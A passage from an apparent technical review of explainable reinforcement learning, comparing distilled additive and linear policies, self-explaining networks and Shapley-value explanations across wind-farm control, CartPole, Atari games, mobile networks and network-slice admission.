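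Ordinary distillation minimises the average squared difference between the expert's action and the imitator's. Bruninx and colleagues use "value-oriented" distillation, which multiplies each squared difference by a weight that rises with the profit in that state, so errors count more in more profitable states.

The two-alarm problem shows why this can help a restricted model. If the state with both alarms on matters a tenth as much as each of the others, the best additive fit becomes 0.15 with no alarm, 0.85 with either one and 1.54 with both. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the right decision in the three states that matter most.

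Raw profit is a poor weight because in some states every controller loses money. If the forecast was too high and the price is positive, the farm can only produce what the wind allows and pay the penalty. The final version therefore uses the extra profit over a simple controller that reacts when the price crosses fixed thresholds.

Bruninx and colleagues trained the controllers on 18 months of Belgian data and tested them on the following six months, in a simulator that accounts for the farm's own effect on the price. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period.

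| Controller | R² with the expert network | Average cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price thresholds | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Full EBM | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| EBM edited by experts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Edited EBM with value weights | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Expert network | – | 0.21 | 93% |

Requiring justifiable effects raised the average cost from 0.36 to 0.63, which would come to about 3.5 million euros a year for this farm if the test months were typical. The value weights recovered about a fifth of that increase without improving the overall fit, so the gain must come from where the errors occur.

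How closely an imitator must match its expert depends on whether errors can build up. An R² of 0.57 is lower than the values for the formulas that failed to make robots walk, which were between 0.66 and 0.73. But each settlement period is a separate episode of 15 steps, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next, while a robot that misplaces a foot has to take its next step from there.

One curve showed that the controller cut output sharply when the price estimate lay between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, and less at prices on either side. The researchers had expected the response to grow steadily as prices fell. They checked the data and found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate lay in this range. They tentatively suggest that other companies' controllers start to react at lower prices, so there is less risk that everyone overshoots together.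 The expert network behaves in the same way, so in this case the distilled curve correctly showed how the original behaves.

Nobody has run the controller on the real farm, and the study doesn't report whether operators found its explanations convincing.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

A weight based on profit still reflects good luck as well as good decisions. Dispoto and colleagues instead use the advantage, which compares an action with the expert's usual behaviour in the same state. Their method, EXPLAIN, trains the imitator on a fixed set of recorded runs, rewarding it for actions with a high advantage and penalising it for straying from the expert's action probabilities. The imitator is a softmax policy whose scores are linear in the inputs, so it is an additive model in which each input's contribution to a score is a straight line.

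In one test, the agent balances a pole by choosing among 100 numbered actions, some of which apply the same force. Plain imitation penalises a harmless swap between two such actions, even though they have the same advantage. Including the advantage raised the average reward and made results more consistent. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough.

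Dispoto and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate an agent that trades a financial instrument. Most of the original agent's many inputs had high importance scores, but the linear model relied mainly on two. It essentially buys when traders want to buy more at the best price than others offer to sell, and sells in the opposite case. This short rule makes a profit only if trading is free, as it was in the experiment. The researchers suggest generalized additive models as a next step, since a linear model may miss more complex behaviour.

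### Linear rules for balancing a pole

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) derives a linear policy from Shapley values. Its method, SILVER, computes the Shapley values of all inputs in each visited state and sorts the states into one cluster per action. It then finds states halfway between two clusters, where the policy presumably favors neither action, and fits a straight boundary through them.

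For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, trained with PPO, the resulting score is

f = −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014

where x and v are the position and speed of the cart, and θ and ω are the angle and angular speed of the pole. The policy pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. It earned the maximum of 500 points in all ten test episodes, as did the rules from two other training algorithms. Once the rule exists, an operator no longer needs the Shapley values, because each term is an exact contribution.

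Qian, Guo and Zhao distilled a PPO agent for the same task in *ReShap* (2026). Their rule pushes right if

0.508 + 0.892x + 5.57v + 38.7θ + 5.94ω

is above 0.5. The two rules weigh the pole's motion very differently. Suppose the cart stands still in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians but is already swinging back at 0.1 radians per second. SILVER's score is +0.05, so its rule pushes left, mainly because of the swing. The other score is 1.85, so that rule pushes right, mainly because of the lean. Qian and colleagues found that policies from the two methods performed about equally well, so good performance doesn't settle which input should decide in this state.

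Errors are also much easier to notice in a readable rule than in the weights of an MLP. SILVER's rules for Mountain Car push the car left when a score is positive and right otherwise. For the PPO agent, the printed score is 0.35 × position − speed − 0.3. In the standard version of the task, position never exceeds 0.6 and speed stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so this score is always negative. The car would always push right and never gain the momentum to leave the valley. But Li and colleagues report that this rule beat the original agent, so the constants must either apply to rescaled inputs or contain an error.

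### Games and features from images

SILVER handles only two actions and a few meaningful inputs. ReShap extends the approach to two video games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, where the agent's only input is the screen image. A convolutional network condenses four successive frames into 16 numbers, which the imitators use as inputs. A third task, Lunar Lander, has eight physical inputs, such as speed and angle.

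Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of each trained agent and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to its actions. The logistic regression computes a linear score for each action and applies softmax, so it is the additive model in this comparison. The table gives each imitator's return as a percentage of the original agent's. It omits the two video games for agents trained with A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm, because those agents always repeated a single action.

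| Task | Original agent | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

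Linear regression's failure is not evidence against additive policies, because the method predicts the action's number and rounds it, although the numbers are only labels. If actions 2 and 8 are equally likely, it predicts 5, which may be an unrelated move. Logistic regression avoids this by giving each action its own score.

Trees did best in four of the seven rows. Qian and colleagues conclude in the abstract that trees generally outperform the other two, but in the discussion they say more cautiously that neither trees nor logistic regression dominates. The comparison also favours trees because the returns come from the full trees, which may be far too large to read, while the trees printed in the paper are cut down to three levels.

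Fidelity, the percentage of states in which the imitator picks the same action as the original, can rank the models differently from return. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree had a fidelity of 78% and the logistic regression 73%, yet the logistic regression's return was more than four times as high. The logistic regression also outperformed the agent itself by choosing different actions in some states. An engineer choosing a policy to deploy would prefer the logistic regression, but someone who wants to know why the original agent fires its engines has more reason to consult the tree.

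Qian and colleagues also tested whether people can follow such a policy. They showed 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, asked which action the tree would output, and recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale. The paper reports the results only as charts. It doesn't compare the tree with another kind of model, so the study can't show whether people understand additive policies better or worse than trees.

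Participants could also answer the questions correctly without knowing what the input features had to do with the game. They read, for example, that "Feature 2" was 6,909.615, and compared such numbers with thresholds. These values are hundreds of times larger than those in the paper's worked examples, so the participants may have seen a different version of the tree.

An additive score can also fail to explain what the agent was doing. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, feature 13 adds 3.4 to the linear score and feature 6 subtracts 3.7. Both numbers are exact, but a player can't tell from them whether the agent was fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. Splitting a feature's contribution among the pixels would mean going back through the convolutional network, where the pixels interact.

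Using pixels as the inputs to an additive model would not help, because the model couldn't tell whether two pixels have the same brightness (the two-alarm problem again), and recognising a ghost requires many such comparisons. Almost any network is additive in the features of its last hidden layer, since its output is usually a weighted sum of them. An additive form therefore explains a decision only if the reader already understands its inputs. Lunar Lander's inputs meet this condition. For example, vertical speed was the most influential input for all three agents, which makes sense because the lander has to land softly.

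In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a small decision tree kept the 100% success rate of the network it imitated. The paper suggests that a self-driving car could use a neural network for perception and a readable tree for planning its path. An additive model could replace the tree if the perception network supplied named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead. Qian and colleagues hope to obtain meaningful features of this kind from models that process both images and language. The contributions would then show that the car braked because of an obstacle 12 metres away, but not whether the obstacle was really there. An investigator would have to look for a false detection in the perception network, which no additive model explains.

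## Explaining policies that are not additive

An additive policy leaves out interactions between inputs so that each input's contribution is exact. To keep interactions, engineers can use an unrestricted network and still divide each decision among its inputs, either by designing the network to output contributions along with its decision or by calculating Shapley values for an ordinary network after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that explanations added after training may be neither robust nor faithful to the model, and gives this as a reason for the growing interest in networks with built-in explanations.

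### Coefficients that change with the state

Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network whose output looks like that of a linear model. In a simple version, to which later researchers added the constant b, the score is

score = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ + b

or θ(x)·x + b for short. The contribution of input i is θᵢ(x) × xᵢ, measured from an input of zero. In a linear model the coefficients are fixed numbers, but here a neural network computes each of them from all the inputs.

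Because the coefficients can depend on the state, the score need not be additive. Suppose θ₁ = x₂, θ₂ = 0 and b = 0, so the score is the product x₁x₂. In state (2, 3), x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes 0, but if x₂ drops to 0, the score also falls to 0. An operator who took the contribution of 0 to mean that x₂ was unimportant would be wrong, because the contributions describe the score in one state and do not show how it changes when the inputs change.

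The contributions are not unique either. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = x₁, the score is the same in every state, but x₂ now contributes all 6. An additive model's contributions are unique as long as its inputs vary freely, but here two different sets of contributions give the same score even then.

Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola limit the freedom with a penalty during training. When the network works directly on the inputs, the penalty measures the distance between the coefficients and the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. In state (2, 3) the gradient of the product is (3, 2) and the coefficients are (3, 0), so the penalty is 2. If the coefficients and the gradient agree, θᵢ(x) correctly predicts the effect of a small change in xᵢ.

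A penalty of zero would force the score's distance from b to double whenever all the inputs double, but it would not make the score additive. Linear scores have this property, and so does the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), which is not additive because the four-state test gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 rather than 0.

### Phones and base stations

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) uses such a network as the actor of a PPO agent and an ordinary network as the critic. In the simulation, three phones move among three base stations, and each phone runs its own copy of the policy. The 13 inputs are the phone's connection status and signal quality for each station, the number of phones connected to each station, the average service quality at each station, and the phone's own service quality. The phone can do nothing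 or toggle its connection to one station.

These actions build an interaction into the task. A sensible phone switches its connection to a station if the signal is good and it is disconnected, or if the signal is poor and it is connected. This is the two-alarm rule again, which no additive score can express. A self-explaining score can. Let g be 1 for a good signal and 0 for a poor one, and let c be 1 for a connected phone and 0 for a disconnected one:

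score for switching = (1 − 2c)g + c − 0.5

The score is +0.5 in the two states where switching is correct and −0.5 in the other two. The signal's coefficient is +1 when the phone is disconnected and −1 when it is connected, so a good signal favours switching only when the phone is disconnected.

In the same formula, an input of 0 always has a contribution of 0, so the explanation for a disconnected phone (c = 0) attributes nothing to its connection status. Yet the signal's coefficient is positive because c = 0. The phone switches because it has a good signal and no connection, but the explanation includes only the signal.

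An engineer could also remove the interaction by redefining the actions. If the phone chose between "be connected" and "be disconnected", a good signal would favour being connected in every state, and an additive score would be enough for this rule. Nowosadko and colleagues did not test an additive policy, so we can't tell from their study how much performance such a policy would lose.

Nowosadko and colleagues trained ten self-explaining agents from different random seeds, each for two million steps, and tested each for 30,000 steps. All ten beat the best hand-written rule, but their returns were slightly below those of a standard network. Agents without the constant b did somewhat worse. Increasing the weight of the penalty tended to lower the return, although the results were scattered and a small weight of 0.001 did better than no penalty.

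The explanations were only partly clear. In one decision the researchers examined, a strong signal from station 1 favoured picking that station, as expected. The phone's connection status with station 3 also favoured station 1, and the researchers could not confidently explain why. They guess that stations 1 and 3 are so close together that phones are often connected to both, and that the network learned this pattern. An additive policy can also learn a misleading pattern, but an engineer could read its effect in every state from one curve. Here the coefficient depends on all 13 inputs, so the engineer has to change the connection status in many states and see how the score changes.

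To describe the policy as a whole, the researchers averaged the contributions for each action. They also sorted 36,000 sets of coefficients into 14 clusters and averaged the typical coefficients of the clusters belonging to each action. They compared both summaries with standard attribution methods, which assign a number to each input of a trained network. For the action of picking station 3, the cluster summary matched the other methods on the sign of most inputs' influence, but not on its size. The average contributions were positive for every input, unlike the other methods' results.

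In the abstract of a 2026 conference version, Nowosadko and colleagues report that the overall explanations correlate strongly with two of these methods, DeepLift and InputXGradient, but they give no numbers there. Some agreement with InputXGradient is expected, because that method multiplies each input by its gradient and the training penalty pulls the coefficients towards the gradient. Agreement with these methods doesn't show that an operator could predict the next action. The researchers write that predicting the network's output for an arbitrary input is challenging, because the part that computes the coefficients is opaque.

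### The action, the return and the predicted return

Shapley values avoid the arbitrary choice of whether x₁ or x₂ gets all the credit for their product, but the analyst still has to decide which quantity to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier studies had applied a standard SHAP program to a policy or a critic without working out what the results meant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), by the same researchers, distinguishes three quantities: the probability of an action, the return the agent earns, and a prediction of that return.

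The action, the predicted return and the actual return each need their own definition of v(S), the value when only the inputs in the set S are available to the agent or observer. For the action, v(S) is the average probability of that action over the visited states that match the known inputs. For the predicted return, it is the average prediction over the same states. For the actual return, it is the return when the agent chooses its action from the known inputs alone in the state being explained and from all its inputs in every other state. Hiding an input can then change the agent's action and therefore its return.

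Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right, although a left turn would lead to the destination by an equally long route. At the next junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the run. Each move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10. The direction and the distance receive equal shares in every row of the table:

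| Junction | Quantity | Both inputs known | Neither known | Share of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second | Return | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

The sign at the first junction determines which way the vehicle turns but does not increase its return, since both routes are equally good. The sign still lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the destination is further away than average. At the second junction the sign is worth 5 points, because a vehicle that could not read it would take the wrong turn half the time.

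In noughts and crosses, dividing the predicted return among the squares can fail to show which ones matter. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets a share of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent has to block the third square, and it might fail to block and lose if it could not see those marks. Beechey and colleagues divide the actual return instead, and in this position the opponent's two squares receive the largest shares.

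An input's rank can also depend on whether we measure its contribution to the action or to the return. In one state of a small grid world from the 2023 paper, the x-coordinate contributes more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best move, so a ranking based only on the probability of the chosen action would put x first. But x also makes the worst move more likely, and the two coordinates contribute equally to the return.

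Shapley values are easy to over-interpret. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates and published a plausible explanation of why one mattered more than the other. They corrected the mistake in 2025 and warned that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. They consider any explanation of why an input received a certain value to be a hypothesis that needs its own test.

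### Credit for an ignored input

The vehicle in the example follows only the direction on the sign, yet the distance receives half the credit for each turn. In the states the vehicle visits, "10 miles" always appears with an arrow to the right, so the distance alone is enough to infer the turn.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a policy's score is f = x₁ and the policy ignores x₂. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Hidden inputs take their average value given the known ones, which gives

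v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = x₁, v({2}) = ρx₂, v({1, 2}) = x₁

The third value is ρx₂ because knowing x₂ changes the expected value of x₁ to ρx₂. If x₂ becomes known before x₁, the expected score changes by ρx₂. If it becomes known after x₁, nothing changes. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

φ₂ = (ρx₂ + 0)/2 = ρx₂/2

φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2

In state (1, 2) with ρ = 0.8, the input that sets the score receives 0.2 and the ignored input receives 0.8. An additive reading gives them 1 and 0, as do Shapley values computed by drawing hidden inputs independently of the known ones.

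An engineer could predict from the additive contribution of 0 that the policy's score won't change if the sensor for x₂ fails and reads 0. The Shapley value of 0.8 instead describes how much x₂ helps an observer infer the score, which is useful to someone who can see x₂ but not x₁ and wants to guess what the agent is about to do.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use draws that match the known inputs, because other draws can create impossible states. They add that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so an input with exactly no influence is rare. This defence is reasonable for the networks they have in mind, but weaker for a short additive formula such as the traffic agent's loss-reward equation, which uses four of ten inputs. With matching draws, demand on the MPLS link could receive credit for that equation's decisions even though the equation has no term for it. Beechey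 and colleagues' framework also accepts the other kind of draw, so an analyst has to report which kind produced the values.

Giving credit to an ignored input is a different problem from concurvity, because it happens even when the formula is known exactly.

### Learning the explanations

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as inputs are added. In one version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, there are 69 billion sets of known inputs to evaluate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate the values instead.

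Explaining actions takes two networks. The first learns v(S). It receives a visited state with a random set of inputs masked and learns to predict the probability that the policy gives to an action. Many states look identical once some of their inputs are masked, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over those states, which is v(S). The second network receives the full state and outputs a Shapley value for each input. Training brings the sum of its values over a random set S close to v(S) − v(∅), and the method samples the sets at the frequencies that make Shapley values the best solution. Explaining the actual return takes an additional network, which learns the return the agent would get if it acted with some inputs hidden.

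Finally, the method adjusts each input's value by the same amount so that the values add up to the full change in probability. If the network outputs 0.3 and 0.1 for two inputs and the full change is 0.6, the corrected values are 0.4 and 0.2. They would add up to 0.6 even if the network were untrained, so the sum can't be used to detect errors in the individual values, although it does check the arithmetic for an additive policy.

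Beechey and Şimşek trained explanation networks for Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 inputs. Each pair of networks needed about two million training updates in total, with no clear increase as the game grew. In a separate test on grids, the number of states affected the amount of training needed much more than the number of inputs did. They could check accuracy only where they could compute exact values. In a version of Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, or a typical error below 0.1. For the large games, they could show that training converged, but not that the explanations were accurate.

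A faster variant drops the network for v(S). At each training step, it draws one state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's action probability in that state in place of v(S). A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the eight-input game, the variant halved the total training time and was about as accurate as training with exact values of v(S), because it avoids the network's errors.

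The explanations also have to be updated when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent together with its explanation networks, this time to explain predicted returns. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the explanation errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly. With 10 or 50, they stayed fairly low. An additive policy needs no separate training for its explanations, because its curves are the explanation and change with it. FastSVERL has the advantage of placing no restriction on the policy, and it leaves the original policy in place. Qian and colleagues also start from Shapley values but end with a simpler policy.

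### Requests that an agent turned away

*Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* (Asdikian, Amro and colleagues, 2025) applies the 2023 method to an agent that admits or rejects requests for network slices. A network slice is a virtual network with its own reserved processing power and bandwidth on shared equipment. An exact optimisation program then checks whether each request would have fitted.

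The simulated network had 15 nodes and received 50 requests per episode. The trained agent admitted 42% of the requests. Half of the requests it rejected, 29% of the total, would have fitted. An operator would want to know why the agent rejected them, so the researchers computed Shapley values for these decisions.

The most important of the 14 inputs described the state of the network, including how well connected its nodes were, how many links existing slices used, and how much bandwidth and processing power was free. Low free capacity mostly pushed the agent towards rejection. The processing power and bandwidth that the slice requested were among the least important inputs, so the agent was responding mainly to congestion and largely ignoring what each customer had asked for.

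Asdikian and colleagues suggest that the requests varied too little for their size to matter. This explanation fits bandwidth, which ranged from 5 to 10 units per link, better than processing power, which ranged from 5 to 20 units per node. The choice of cases may also have affected the result, because large requests are less likely to fit, and an analysis restricted to requests that would have fitted leaves out many of the cases in which size matters most. The same inputs might rank higher in an analysis of all rejections.

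When total capacity is fixed, free bandwidth determines occupied bandwidth, so matching draws split the credit for congestion between them. The agent also remembers earlier requests, and the contributions of the 14 current inputs do not show the effect of that memory separately. Despite these complications, the ranking gives an operator who expects small requests to get through a busy network a reason to test whether the agent ever lets them through.

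The Shapley values do not show why the agent did better by being cautious, but the reward partly explains it. Admitting a request that fits gives a reward equal to its ratio of revenue to cost, between 0 and 1, and admitting one that does not fit gives −0.4. Rejecting a request gives 0.4 if it would not have fitted and 0 if it would. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and the agent's inputs imply a 60% chance that the request fits. The average reward is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14 for admitting it and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for rejecting it. Even without considering later requests, the agent does slightly better by rejecting a request that will probably fit. An operator who finds the agent too cautious should look at these rewards before changing the inputs.

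### Why the action earns reward

An additive policy would also have left the benefit of rejecting unexplained. Its curves would show exactly how congestion moved the score towards rejection, but the benefit depends on the reward and on what happens in the network afterwards, neither of which is part of the actor.

The return can contain interactions even when the best policy is additive and the task is very simple. Take the dispatcher from the first section again, with one-second jobs, no arrivals after the new job and a penalty of one point per second for each job in the system. Joining the shorter queue needs only the additive score qB − qA, and under that policy the total penalties are:

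| Jobs at A | Jobs at B | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 36 |

Three extra jobs at A raise the penalty by 12 points when B has two jobs and by 15 when B has five. If B's queue is short, the new job can go there to avoid the backlog at A, but if both queues are long, it has to wait wherever it goes. The four-state test gives 36 − 21 − 21 + 9 = 3 instead of zero, so no sum of one curve for A and one for B can reproduce these penalties. An additive critic would therefore predict some of them wrongly, and reading its curves would not explain the return.

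To explain why server B is the right choice in state (5, 2), an operator has to compare the penalties that follow each action, 24 points for A and 21 for B. A simulator can provide both figures, and a critic that estimates each action's return can approximate them. The policy's curves show only that the longer queue at A made B more likely.

The return-based Shapley values of Beechey and colleagues measure how much the agent gains from knowing each input. If the dispatcher could see neither queue in state (5, 2) and picked each server half the time, the average penalty would be 22.5. Seeing both queues therefore lowers the penalty by 1.5 points, and the Shapley values divide this gain between the two queues. In state (3, 3), both servers are equally good, so there is no gain to divide.

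This calculation works for any policy, including an additive one. For an additive policy, the curves show how each input contributes to the action, and the calculation shows how much each input contributes to the return. Even with an additive actor, though, the analyst has to estimate the agent's return with some of its inputs hidden, which takes a simulator or a large amount of recorded experience.
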